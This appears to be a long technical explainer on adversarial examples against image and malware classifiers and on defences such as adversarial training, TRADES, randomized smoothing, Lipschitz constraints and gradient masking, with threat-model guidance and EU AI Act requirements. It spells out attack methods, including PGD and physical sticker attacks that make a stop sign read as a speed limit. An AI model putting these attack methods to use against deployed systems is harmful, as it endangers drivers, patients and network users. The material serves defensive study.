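# Adversarial Training, Randomized Smoothing, Lipschitz Constraints and Gradient Masking as Defences for Safety-Critical Models

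## What adversarial examples are and how models are defended

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. In the standard case, a classifier (a model that sorts inputs into classes) labels a photograph correctly. An attacker then changes many of the pixel values by amounts too small for a person to notice, and the classifier gives the altered copy a different label, often with high confidence. Researchers have also produced adversarial examples for sound, video, text, network traffic and program files. The weakness matters most where people or machines act on a model's output without checking it, as in a car's perception system or a tool that reads medical scans.

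Attacks of this kind on simple spam filters go back to at least 2004, according to the taxonomy of attacks on machine learning by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025). In 2013 two groups independently developed a general method that uses the model's own gradients to guide the alteration. Biggio, Corona and colleagues used it against detectors of malicious PDF files in *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time*. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) used it against deep image classifiers in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, which coined the term "adversarial example". For every image they tried, on every network they studied, they found a misclassified copy that was hard to tell from the original by eye. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) offered a simple explanation for such examples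 and a single-step attack.

### Why a small change can move a score a long way

A linear classifier multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the products to get a score. It picks one class if the score is positive and the other if it is negative.

Consider a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, which makes 3,072 inputs, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose that the weights have an average size of 0.01, and that an attacker may change each input by at most 8/255, or about 0.031. (An ordinary digital image stores each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so this is a shift of eight steps.) To raise the score, the attacker increases every input that has a positive weight and decreases every input that has a negative one. Each change adds only about 0.0003 to the score, but all of them push the same way:

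3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.96

An image that scored −0.5 now scores +0.46, and the label flips. In general, according to Goodfellow and colleagues, the score can grow by up to ε·m·n, where ε is the largest change to any one input, m the average size of a weight and n the number of inputs. With more inputs, an attacker can change the score more, even though the limit on each input stays the same. The actual change may be smaller than ε·m·n because a pixel that is already nearly black or white cannot always move the full distance.

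Random noise of the same size has far less effect. If every weight has a size of exactly 0.01 and the attacker picks the direction of each change by tossing a coin, most of the effects cancel, and the score typically moves by about 0.017, some 55 times less than when the attacker chooses each direction deliberately. Experiments on real networks show the same gap. In one comparison on handwritten digits by Szegedy and colleagues, adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to 0%, while random noise with a standard deviation of 1 left the digits hardly readable and accuracy still at 51%. Testing with random disturbances is therefore a poor way to find this weakness, or rare failures of any kind. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) point out in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that if a system fails once in a billion cases, a million random trials have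 just under a 0.1% chance of exposing it.

Researchers dispute whether the same arithmetic explains deep networks. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that it does, because engineers build these networks from nearly linear parts to make them easier to train. Their main evidence was that an attack derived from this assumption works. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, changes of up to 0.25 per pixel produced an error rate of 99.9% in a shallow classifier and 89.4% in a deeper network. But the attack could succeed for other reasons. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption directly by tracing how a network's output changes along a straight line away from an input, and found more non-linearity in the direction of the attack than in random directions.

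*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) reviews several other explanations. One is that networks rely on patterns that predict the class well but that people cannot perceive. Another draws on a proof, for a simplified statistical model, that robust classification needs far more training data than ordinary classification. The number of input dimensions also seems to matter in practice. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) reports evidence for this effect, but also finds that real data violate key assumptions of the geometric theories that predict it. The linear example is best read as showing that many small changes are enough to cause the problem, not that they are the only cause. Someone can choose a defence before this dispute is settled.

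### What the attacker may change and what the attacker knows

No model can withstand an attacker who may replace the input with anything at all, so a claim of robustness needs a threat model: a statement of what the attacker may change, by how much, and what the attacker knows. Most research measures the amount of change with a norm, a rule that turns a whole list of changes into one number. Write δ for the change, with entries δ₁ to δₙ, one for each input value. Two norms are in common use:

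- the ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, max |δᵢ|;
- the ℓ2 norm is the straight-line length of the whole change, √(δ₁² + … + δₙ²).

The measured size of a change depends on the norm. Shifting one value in the 3,072-input image by 8/255 gives a change with an ℓ∞ norm of 0.031, and so does shifting every value by 8/255. The ℓ2 norm is also 0.031 for the single shift, but about 1.74 when every value shifts. A claim that a model withstands changes "of size 0.5" therefore means little unless the norm is given.

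The perturbation radius, ε, is the largest change that the threat model allows. For an input x with true class y, the altered input x + δ is an adversarial example if the norm of δ is at most ε and the model assigns x + δ to a class other than y. This definition assumes that a perturbation within ε does not change the true class, so ε must be small enough for that to hold.

Real attackers do not always keep their changes within a norm bound. NIST describes a case in which people evaded a commercial detector of phishing pages by cropping, masking or blurring images, which can change some pixels by far more than any small ε. Carlini and colleagues concede that norm-bounded threat models are highly limited and do not match real threats well. They still defend robustness within the norm as necessary, though not sufficient, for robustness to realistic attacks, because a model that fails within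 the norm will almost certainly fail against those attacks too.

The threat model also covers what the attacker knows. A white-box attack assumes full knowledge of the model, its weights and its defence. In a black-box attack, the attacker either can only query the model and read its answers, or creates adversarial examples for a substitute model trained to imitate the target and then uses them on the target. Using a substitute works because different networks often make the same mistakes. Queries alone can also be enough, and according to NIST, recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000.

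An adaptive attack is one designed against the particular defence in use. An attacker who knows every weight of a model may still run a standard attack with its default settings, which is not adaptive and which Carlini and colleagues consider a test of very limited value. They follow Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, under which the defender assumes that the attacker knows how the defence works, and keeps secret only what is easy to replace, such as fresh random numbers. A model that withstands every white-box attack also withstands black-box attacks, but the reverse does not hold.

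### How an attacker finds the change: FGSM and PGD

Training adjusts a model's weights to lower its loss, a number L(x, y) that measures how wrong the model is on input x when the true class is y. An attacker instead holds the weights fixed and changes the input to raise the loss. To choose the change, the attacker uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, ∇ₓL(x, y), which gives how fast the loss changes as each input value increases. Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes gradients for training, also computes this one efficiently.

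The one-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues, the fast gradient sign method or FGSM, moves every input value by the full amount ε in whichever direction raises the loss:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

Here sign gives +1 for a positive entry, −1 for a negative one and 0 for zero. For a two-class linear classifier, this is the attack in the worked example above, and no other change within the same ℓ∞ radius increases the loss more. For a deep network it is an approximation, because the slope may change within a distance ε of x.

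Projected gradient descent, or PGD, deals with this by taking many small steps and computing a new gradient at each. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard attack. In the ℓ∞ norm each step has the form

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)) )

where xₜ is the altered input after t steps, α is the step size and Π stands for projection, which returns the result to the nearest point within ε of the original. The input must also remain a valid image, so in practice the attacker clips each value to the range from 0 to 255, as *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) notes.

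Take ε = 8 and α = 2, both in steps of 1/255, and follow three pixel values through one step of an attack already under way:

| Original value | Current value | Sign of gradient | After adding α · sign | Allowed range | New value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 127 | + | 129 | 112 to 128 | 128 |
| 200 | 196 | + | 198 | 192 to 208 | 198 |
| 3 | 1 | − | −1 | 0 to 11 | 0 |

The value that began at 120 exceeds its limit by one, so projection brings it back to 128. The value that began at 200 stays within its range, so projection leaves it unchanged. The radius alone would let the value that began at 3 fall to −5, but pixel values cannot go below 0. The attacker applies the same rule to all 3,072 values at once, recomputes the gradient at the new image, and repeats. Biggio and colleagues had already combined a gradient step with projection back to a maximum distance in their 2013 attacks.

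PGD can get stuck because the loss may have many separate peaks within the radius. Attackers therefore start it from several random points near the original and keep the result with the highest loss. To see how much the starting point matters, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starts around each of a handful of test images. The runs ended at many different altered images, but their final losses were similar. From this they conjectured that an attack that uses only gradients will rarely do much better than PGD, though they added that isolated, much higher peaks might still exist. PGD can prove that an adversarial example exists by finding one, but if it fails, one may still exist among the changes it did not try.

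### How to read the accuracy figures

Papers on defences report several kinds of accuracy, and confusing them can lead readers to misjudge a model. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that the model classifies correctly. Defenders really want to know the true robust accuracy, which is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly both unaltered and under every change within ε. Nobody can compute this exactly for most networks of practical size. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, cite a proof that, for a common type of network, deciding whether even a single input meets this standard is NP-complete. The computing time of every known exact method can therefore grow extremely fast with the size of the network.

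Two measures are used to estimate a model's robustness. Empirical robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly after a named set of attacks. Certified accuracy is the share that the model classifies correctly and for which a proof shows that no change within ε can alter the prediction. The distance that such a proof covers for a given input is the input's certified radius. The proof shows only that the prediction is stable, not that it is correct. Brau and colleagues stress that a model can be confidently wrong about an input and still have a valid certificate there, which guarantees that it will remain wrong nearby. Certified accuracy excludes those inputs.

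The true robust accuracy must lie between the two figures. Every input that counts towards certified accuracy is safe from all changes within ε, so it also counts towards the true figure, and the certified figure cannot be the higher of the two. Every input on which an attack succeeds has an adversarial example within ε, so it does not count towards the true figure. Attacks may miss some adversarial examples but cannot invent any, and the empirical figure therefore cannot be too low. Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026), in *LiST*, write the relation in one line:

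certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ empirical robust accuracy

Suppose a model classifies 850 of 1,000 test images correctly. Attacks find adversarial examples for 300 of these, and a proof rules them out for 400 of the other 550. Clean accuracy is then 85%, empirical robust accuracy is 55% and certified accuracy is 40%. The true robust accuracy is between 40% and 55%, because nobody has found or ruled out an adversarial example for the remaining 150 images. A stronger attack can lower the upper figure and a tighter proof can raise the lower one, without any change to the model.

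A certified figure and an empirical figure bound robust accuracy from below and above only when both are for the same model, test inputs, norm and ε. When the proof is statistical, as in randomized smoothing, the certified figure also has a small, stated chance of error.

### Four approaches to defence

Adversarial training uses an attack, usually PGD, to alter the inputs at each training step and trains the model to classify the altered inputs correctly. It gives no proof of robustness, so a defender can only measure robustness by attacking the trained model, for instance with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks.

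Randomized smoothing adds random noise to many copies of an input, uses an ordinary network (the base classifier) to label each copy, and returns the class with the most votes. The certified radius, usually measured in the ℓ2 norm, grows with the winning class's share of the vote. Each decision requires many forward passes (evaluations of the network).

A Lipschitz-constrained network limits how much its output can change per unit of change in its input. The wider the margin between the highest class score and the next highest, the larger the input change needed to close it, so a certified radius can be computed directly from the margin. This takes one forward pass, and the guarantee is deterministic.

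These three approaches aim to change the model's decisions so that fewer inputs have a misclassified neighbour within ε. Gradient masking leaves most of those neighbours misclassified but hides them from gradient-based search. *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (2018) defines it as any defence that works by making the gradient useless to attack algorithms, for example because it is too small, too noisy or points the wrong way. The paper also notes that a defender can do this unintentionally.

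A model that first rounds every pixel value to a coarse scale masks its gradients. Its output does not change between one rounding threshold and the next, so the gradient and its sign are zero, and a PGD step adds nothing to the image. The attack ends where it began and counts as a failure, although a shift large enough to cross a few thresholds might still flip the label. An attacker can find such a shift without the model's gradients. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) did so against masked models by computing the attack on a substitute model with usable gradients and then transferring it. When a defence masks gradients, the empirical robust accuracy under PGD can be far above the true robust accuracy, though it is still a correct upper bound.

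## How to state what a safety-critical system needs from a defence

An engineer can judge a defence only against a stated requirement. A network that withstands every change of up to 8/255 per pixel may suit a system whose attackers edit image files, yet do little for one whose attackers put stickers on road signs. The people responsible for a system therefore need written answers to five questions before they compare defences:

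1. Who might attack the system, what would they want, and what access would they have?
2. Which changes could they make to the input, and at what point between the outside world and the model?
3. How much time does the system have for each decision?
4. What does a wrong answer cost, and what does an abstention cost? (An abstention is a refusal to classify an input, which hands it to a person or a fallback system.)
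5. Does the safety case, the documented argument that the system is safe enough to use, need a proof of robustness, or will test results do?

### Attackers and their access

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the current NIST taxonomy of attacks, classifies attackers by goal, capability and knowledge. Attackers often want the model to give a wrong answer, but some want to disrupt the service. In an energy-latency attack, the attacker submits inputs that make the model use more time or power, and needs only the ability to query it. A defence that sends doubtful inputs for human review, or runs extra computation on them, gives such an attacker a way to overload the system without causing any wrong labels.

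The requirement also depends on which errors an attacker wants to cause. A malware author wants a malicious file to be classified as harmless and seldom gains from having a harmless file classified as malicious, so the requirement for a malware detector can be limited to robustness on malicious files.

An attacker may see a model's confidence scores or only its final labels, and may know its design but not its weights. Vassilev and colleagues call full knowledge a very strong assumption, and say analysts make it to test a system against the worst case. The assumption is realistic for software that runs on customers' own computers, because an attacker can buy a copy and take it apart.

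Some systems have no likely attacker. Brau and colleagues observe that the mathematics of worst-case changes does not depend on intent, so the same methods can protect against disturbances that arise by chance. But ordinary noise seldom produces the worst case, so a team that faces only noise should ask whether worst-case protection is worth the loss of accuracy.

Adversarial training, randomized smoothing, Lipschitz constraints and gradient masking all deal with changes to a trained model's input. If an attacker can reach the training data or the model's weights, the system needs other protection as well.

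### Time, errors and abstentions

A camera running at 30 frames a second delivers a new frame every 33 ms. Suppose that reading the sensor, finding the sign in the picture and passing on the result take 18 ms. That leaves 15 ms for the classifier, enough for three consecutive forward passes of 5 ms each. Parallel hardware can raise the number, at extra cost. The time limit can rule out a method regardless of its accuracy. Brau and colleagues judge that even the faster, approximate methods of formal verification, which try to prove a trained network robust around a given input, are too slow for real-time use.

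The number of decisions also affects what error rate is acceptable. The same camera produces 108,000 frames an hour, so an error rate of 0.1% per frame means 108 wrong frames an hour. Scattered errors may do no harm if the car combines many frames before it acts. But a sticker on a sign can cause the same error in frame after frame, so the requirement should cover the whole approach to a sign as well as each frame.

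For abstentions there is a simple rule. Let p be the chance that the model's answer is wrong, C_w the cost of a wrong answer and C_a the cost of an abstention. Answering costs p·C_w on average, so the system should abstain when

p > C_a / C_w

If missing a tumour is as bad as 200 extra readings by a radiologist, the system should abstain whenever the chance of error exceeds 0.5%. This rule works for ordinary errors, where past results give a reasonable estimate of that chance. It can fail under attack, because a model is often highly confident about an adversarial example. A stricter policy refuses every input whose certified radius is smaller than ε.

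That policy can produce more refusals than people can handle. Suppose a hospital takes 1,000 images a day and its radiologists have time to re-read 100. The model from the earlier accuracy example gives 850 correct answers per 1,000 images and has proofs for 400 of those answers. Under the strict policy, it would refuse at least the 450 images it classifies correctly but without a proof, more than four times what the radiologists can re-read. The requirement should therefore limit the share of images the model may refuse.

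Abstention can still be valuable. The phishing-page detector mentioned earlier sent its uncertain cases to security analysts. Vassilev and colleagues report that researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 such cases. The detector had not passed these pages as harmless, but we cannot tell from this sample how many other pages fooled it with high confidence, because it did not send those to the analysts.

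False alarms need their own limit. If a malware detector scans a million harmless files a day and blocks one in a thousand, its users face 1,000 false alarms daily.

### Proof or test results

If n independent tests produce no failure, the tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n, so 3,000 tests without a failure support a claim that the rate is below about 0.1%. This claim holds only for inputs and attacks like those in the tests, so it does not cover a new attack.

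A proof covers new attacks as long as they stay within its radius. A safety case that relies on a proof should give the norm and the radius, and say whether the proof must be certain or may carry a small chance of error, as in randomized smoothing. It should also say whether the developer needs certificates only for a set of test inputs before release, or for each decision in operation. "The model must be robust" is too vague to check, so the requirement should be more like "Certified accuracy of at least 60% on the agreed test set, for changes with an ℓ2 norm of up to 0.5, with at most a 0.1% chance of error per certificate."

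### Three hypothetical systems

The table lists assumed answers to the five questions for three invented systems. A real project would replace these answers with its own.

| | Vehicle camera classifier | Radiology reader | Malware detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Name the traffic sign in each frame | Flag chest X-rays with a suspected tumour | Decide whether a program file is malicious |
| Attacker and access | A saboteur who can alter signs but not the car's electronics, and who may have studied the software in a similar car | An insider who can edit stored images, for instance for insurance fraud, and may have a copy of the model | Criminal groups who own a copy, try files against it and adapt after each update |
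| Possible changes | Stickers and patches; also lighting, viewing angle and sensor noise | Small edits to pixel values anywhere in the image; scanner noise | Any edit to the file's bytes that leaves the program working |
| Time per decision | 33 ms per frame | Seconds or minutes per image | About a second per file |
| Cost of a wrong answer | A possible collision | A missed or late diagnosis | An infected network |
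| Cost of an abstention | High: the car must slow down or rely on its map and other sensors | Low: a radiologist reads the image, for up to 10% of images | Moderate: the system runs the file in isolation first, for up to 1% of files |
| Evidence needed | Proof for small pixel changes; test results for stickers, lighting and angle | Proof, with a small stated chance of error allowed | Results of repeated tests by attackers who know the defence |

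### Physical attacks

An attacker who cannot reach the car's electronics has to change the scene in front of the camera. The change must then work from many distances and angles and in different light. A common way to design one is to take a set of such transformations t and look for the change δ that raises the average loss over all of them:

maximise the average over t of L( t(x + δ), y )

Vassilev and colleagues call this method expectation over transformation. A pattern that works only in one exact photograph scores badly on this average, so the search favours patterns that still work when the viewpoint changes.

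Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) used a closely related method in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*. They optimised a pattern of black and white stickers over many images of a stop sign, so that a road-sign classifier would label it as a speed limit sign. Then they stuck the pattern on a real sign. The classifier gave the intended false label in 100% of images taken in laboratory conditions and in 84.8% of video frames captured from a moving vehicle, so a majority vote over those frames would still have given the wrong label.

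The attackers had full access to the classifier, and they attacked only the step that names a sign. A complete driving system must also find the sign in the picture. Vassilev and colleagues say this makes an attack harder, because the attacker has to fool the system in many candidate regions of different sizes. Another group nevertheless designed ShapeShifter, an attack against detectors of this kind.

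Vassilev and colleagues describe similar physical attacks on face recognition. In one, researchers printed a pattern on spectacle frames that let the wearer escape recognition or pass as someone else. People who attack such systems for money often use cruder methods. In the second half of 2020, the identity service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks, which included masks, deepfakes and pictures of other people. US prosecutors later described a man who used wigs to verify fake driver's licences. These cruder methods don't require a gradient, so a test plan with only gradient attacks would miss them.

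### Where norm-bounded changes describe the danger badly

Stickers fit a norm-bounded threat model poorly. If stickers turn 50 pixels of a 32-by-32 colour image, about 5% of its area, from black to white, the ℓ∞ norm of the change is 1, the largest possible and about 32 times the usual limit of 8/255. The ℓ2 norm is √150, or about 12.2, compared with 1.74 in the earlier example, where every value shifted by 8/255.

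Raising ε to 12.2 would cover the stickers, but it would also allow changes that turn some images into a blank grey square, for which no label is right. If an image's values have a standard deviation of 0.2, replacing them all with their average produces such a square, and the ℓ2 norm of the change is 0.2 × √3,072, or about 11.1. It is better to describe the stickers directly, for example as any change to a connected patch of up to 5% of the image.

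Changes in lighting and position can also have large norms. Adding 0.1 to every pixel value makes a picture slightly brighter, but the change has an ℓ∞ norm of 0.1, more than three times 8/255. If a picture consists of vertical black and white stripes one pixel wide, moving it sideways by one pixel changes every pixel value by the maximum amount, although a person sees the same stripes.

These changes depend on only a few numbers, so a tester can search them systematically. With rotations from −30° to 30° in steps of 1°, and shifts of up to three pixels in each direction, there are 61 × 7 × 7 = 2,989 versions of each test image. The search could still miss a failure between two steps, but PGD within a small ε does not explore this range.

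For program files, numerical distance is almost unrelated to what an attacker can do. On common PC processors, changing one byte from 116 to 117 can turn "jump if equal" into "jump if not equal" and break the program. Adding a megabyte of meaningless data to the end of the file usually doesn't change its behaviour. Inserting a byte near the start shifts all the later ones, so the two versions differ at almost every position.

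The same difficulty affects other security data. A record of network traffic may contain both a packet count and a byte count, and an attacker cannot freely change one without changing the other. Vassilev and colleagues cite two research groups who found that attacks designed for continuous data such as images produced impossible examples when applied to network data. Both groups then built attacks that respect such constraints, so a malware detector's resistance to an image-style attack is weak evidence that it is safe.

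Robustness can be defined more generally, without a norm. For each input x, let S(x) be the set of inputs that an attacker could produce from it in practice without changing its true class. The model is robust at x if it classifies every member of S(x) correctly. A norm ball is one choice of S(x), and it is reasonable when an attacker edits stored images, as in the radiology example. For the vehicle camera, a norm ball describes sensor noise better than sabotage, since anyone able to set individual pixel values would already have access to the car's electronics. Norm balls remain useful because most proofs of robustness cover them. The safety case should specify which real dangers the ball represents and which need separate tests.

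### What laws and standards require

The main laws and standards on the subject let developers set the numerical thresholds. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act mentions adversarial examples and requires high-risk AI systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" throughout their lifecycle, as worded on the European Commission's *Article 15* page. It doesn't set a threshold or prescribe a defence. Providers must state in the instructions for use how accurate the system is and how they measured its accuracy.

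Article 15 of the EU AI Act covers accidents and attacks in separate paragraphs. Systems must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and backup or fail-safe plans may help. They must also resist outsiders who try to exploit their weaknesses, with measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to adversarial examples. The same duty extends to poisoned training data and poisoned components, so a defence against adversarial examples meets only part of it. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, by Nolte and colleagues, identifies shortcomings in these provisions and tries to connect their legal terms with those of machine-learning research.

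The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), or Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed these duties, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that fall under the safety laws in Annex I. Systems on the market before the relevant date must comply only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

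The three hypothetical systems would fall under different rules:

- **The radiology reader.** Legal 500, in *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), gives medical devices as an example of the products with the 2028 date. If the reader counts as high-risk, Article 15 will apply to it from then. The Commission may limit specific duties where product law already gives equal protection.
- **The vehicle camera.** Copies of Annex I published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya and on the data-sharing site Hugging Face place motor-vehicle approval law in Section B. For products in that section, Article 15 does not apply directly. The Act instead tells the Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes vehicle rules.
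- **The malware detector.** Recital 55 of the Act, which Mishcon de Reya also reproduces, states that components used solely for cybersecurity should not count as safety components of critical infrastructure. The Commission's draft guidelines take the same view, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*. The detector is therefore probably not high-risk by that route.

Harmonised standards may eventually make "appropriate level" more precise. A provider that follows one is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirement. But the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only a standard on quality management, according to European Parliament Research's overview *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). Legal 500 points out that the new dates are fixed and do not depend on the standards, so a developer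 may have to justify its own robustness figure.

International standards concentrate on method. ISO/IEC 24029 covers how to assess the robustness of neural networks, and its second part (2023) explains how to prove robustness properties with formal methods. Under ISO/PAS 8800 (2024), which covers the safety of AI in road vehicles, manufacturers should derive safety requirements and support them with evidence. In aviation, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks applicants to define and verify the stability and robustness of their models in the second version of its machine learning guidance (2024). None of these documents sets a general pass mark for adversarial robustness or requires a particular defence.

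The NIST taxonomy is voluntary. Vassilev and colleagues explain that it sets no acceptable level of risk because that depends heavily on the application. They name three classes of defence that have proved resilient: adversarial training, randomized smoothing and formal verification. They say all three trade accuracy for robustness and need extra computing. Lipschitz-constrained networks are not among the three. They mention defences that rely on masked gradients only as examples of what attackers have already bypassed.

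## How adversarial training works and what it costs

Adversarial training is the most widely used defence against adversarial examples. The engineer alters inputs to fool the network, then trains the network on them. This changes only the network's weights, so it runs as fast as before. However, training takes much longer, and the network usually makes more mistakes on unaltered inputs.

### The min–max objective

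Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss over the training data small. Mądry and colleagues replaced the loss on each input with the largest loss that any allowed change could cause:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over δ in S of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

Here f_θ is the network with weights θ, and S is the set of changes that the threat model allows, usually a norm ball of radius ε. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem and the outer minimum is the defender's. S can also be a set of larger changes, such as stickers of limited size, if the engineer has an attack that can search it.

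No known method finds the inner maximum quickly for a large network, so engineers approximate it with PGD. One update of the weights goes like this:

1. Draw a batch of training images with their labels, say 128 of them.
2. Move each image to a random point within ε of the original.
3. Hold the weights fixed and take K steps of PGD to raise the loss.
4. Compute the loss on the altered images, using the true labels, and its gradient with respect to the weights.
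5. Adjust the weights slightly to lower that loss, discard the altered images and draw the next batch.

Common settings for small colour images are ε = 8/255, ten steps and a step size of 2/255. Ten steps can move a pixel value by 20/255, enough to cross its entire allowed range of 16/255. The attack has to start again at each update because the weights have changed. A network trained on a fixed set of adversarial examples can learn to handle those and still fail on new ones.

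### Why no guarantee follows

Let M be the true inner maximum for one image and A the loss that PGD reaches. PGD only tries changes within S, so A can't exceed M, but it may be much lower. Training lowers A, but a low A doesn't guarantee a low M. If A is 0.2, M could be 0.2 or 3.

Proving that a network's label cannot flip requires an upper bound U on M, the highest loss that any allowed change to the input can cause, and adversarial training does not provide one. The usual loss is −ln p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the true class. If U is below ln 2, or about 0.69, the true class keeps more than half of the probability under every allowed change, so the label cannot flip.

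Mądry and colleagues had a mathematical reason to expect the method to work. Danskin's theorem implies that the gradient of the loss at the worst-case input gives a correct direction for lowering the worst-case loss. But the theorem assumes smooth functions and the true worst-case input, and PGD finds only a good candidate for that input.

Stronger attacks show how much a weaker one can miss. Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, trained a small image network, ResNet-18, with ten-step PGD. They used CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes. Their results for this one network were:

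| Attack on the test images | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 85.04% |
| FGSM, one step | 56.96% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 49.12% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 47.51% |
| AutoAttack | 44.28% |

Testing with only 20 steps of PGD would have overstated this network's robustness by at least 4.8 points. The choice of attack can also change which of two defences looks better. An add-on module called CIFS raised accuracy under 20-step PGD from 49.12% to 51.30%, but lowered it under AutoAttack from 44.28% to 43.65%. Gonçalves and colleagues' own module raised accuracy by 9.5 points under 20-step PGD, but only 3.0 under AutoAttack.

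### TRADES and its weight

The objective above trains only on attacked images. TRADES, from *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019), has separate terms for accuracy and stability:

TRADES loss = −ln p_y(x) + β · max over δ in S of KL( p(x) ‖ p(x + δ) )

Here p(x) is the list of class probabilities for the unaltered image, and p_y(x) is the entry for the true class. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ pᵢ(x) · ln( pᵢ(x) / pᵢ(x + δ) ), which is zero when p(x) and p(x + δ) are the same and grows as they become more different. This term does not use the true label, so it can be small even where the network is wrong, as long as δ barely changes the probabilities.

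The weight β sets how much stability counts relative to clean accuracy. Take two networks and one image, with only two classes:

| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of true class, unaltered | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Probability of true class, attacked | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Accuracy term | 0.105 | 0.223 |
| Stability term before weighting | 0.226 | 0.026 |
| TRADES loss with β = 0.5 | 0.219 | 0.236 |
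| TRADES loss with β = 5 | 1.237 | 0.352 |

With β at 0.5, network A would have the lower loss because it is more confident on the clean image, but with β at 5, network B would have a much lower loss because its output barely changes under attack. The engineer chooses β before training and must retrain to try another value.

RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests defended image classifiers with AutoAttack, allows a rough comparison of TRADES with plain adversarial training. On CIFAR-10 with ℓ∞ changes of about 8/255, the original TRADES network has 84.92% clean accuracy and 53.08% robust accuracy. The network of Mądry and colleagues, which has the same architecture, has 87.14% and 44.04%. The loss function does not account for all of the nine-point difference in robust accuracy, because plain adversarial training reaches 53.42% on a network of the same depth but twice the width if training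 stops at the right moment, for reasons explained below.

### Computing cost

Each PGD step takes one forward pass to compute the loss and one backward pass to compute the gradient. After K steps, updating the weights takes one more forward and backward pass. Ordinary training takes only one such pair per update, so adversarial training takes about K + 1 times as much computation, or about 11 times as much with ten steps.

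This rule slightly overstates the cost because the backward passes differ. A backward pass that updates weights takes about twice the work of a forward pass, while one that only finds the gradient for the image takes about the same work as a forward pass. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, used these figures to count the work for TRADES with ten attack steps, in units of one forward pass:

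- 20 for the ten attack steps;
- 1 to get the clean prediction that the attack needs;
- 2 to run the clean and attacked images for the final loss;
- 4 for the backward pass through both.

The total is 27 units, compared with 3 for an ordinary update, so training takes nine times as much computation. By the same count, plain adversarial training takes 20 + 3 = 23 units, or 7.7 times as much. A network that normally takes ten hours to train would take between about 77 and 110 hours, and the developer has to repeat this training for each new version or change of ε.

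An adversarially trained network needs one forward pass per decision, like any other network of its size, so adversarial training uses none of the 15 ms per frame that the classifier has in the traffic-sign example. However, the most robust networks tend to be large. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that an engineer can halve a network's size with no expected loss of robustness by training it on more images, which takes about 10% more training compute. This is usually worthwhile for a system with a tight time limit.

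### Free and single-step training

Two ways of reducing the compute needed for adversarial training appeared in 2019 and 2020. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (2019) computes the gradients for both the weights and the image in a single backward pass. It uses one to update the weights and the other to update the attack, and repeats this several times on the same batch. To keep the total compute near that of ordinary training, the engineer makes fewer passes through the data, for example 25 instead of 200 when each batch is repeated eight times. RobustBench lists the resulting network at 41.47% robust accuracy, 2.6 points below the network of Mądry and colleagues with the same architecture.

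*Fast is better than free* (2020) returned to FGSM, the single-step attack, but started it from a random point within ε. Each update needs two pairs of forward and backward passes, about twice the computation of ordinary training. This gave 43.21% robust accuracy and 83.34% clean accuracy on a much smaller network.

Single-step training can fail abruptly, in a way known as catastrophic overfitting. Within a short stretch of training, accuracy under PGD collapses, often to nearly zero, while accuracy under FGSM stays high or even rises. An engineer who watches only the FGSM figure sees nothing wrong. The cause is that FGSM takes one full-length step in the direction that the gradient gives at its starting point. The network can lower the loss at the end of that step without lowering it along the way. Suppose that the loss changes like this as an attacker moves an image along the gradient's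 direction:

| Distance moved, in steps of 1/255 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.2 | 1.5 | 2.4 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| Probability of the true class | 0.82 | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.33 | 0.82 |

FGSM jumps straight to a perturbation of 8, where the network still classifies the image correctly. PGD with a step size of 2 finds the error at 4, after two steps. This is in effect gradient masking against FGSM, though nobody intended it.

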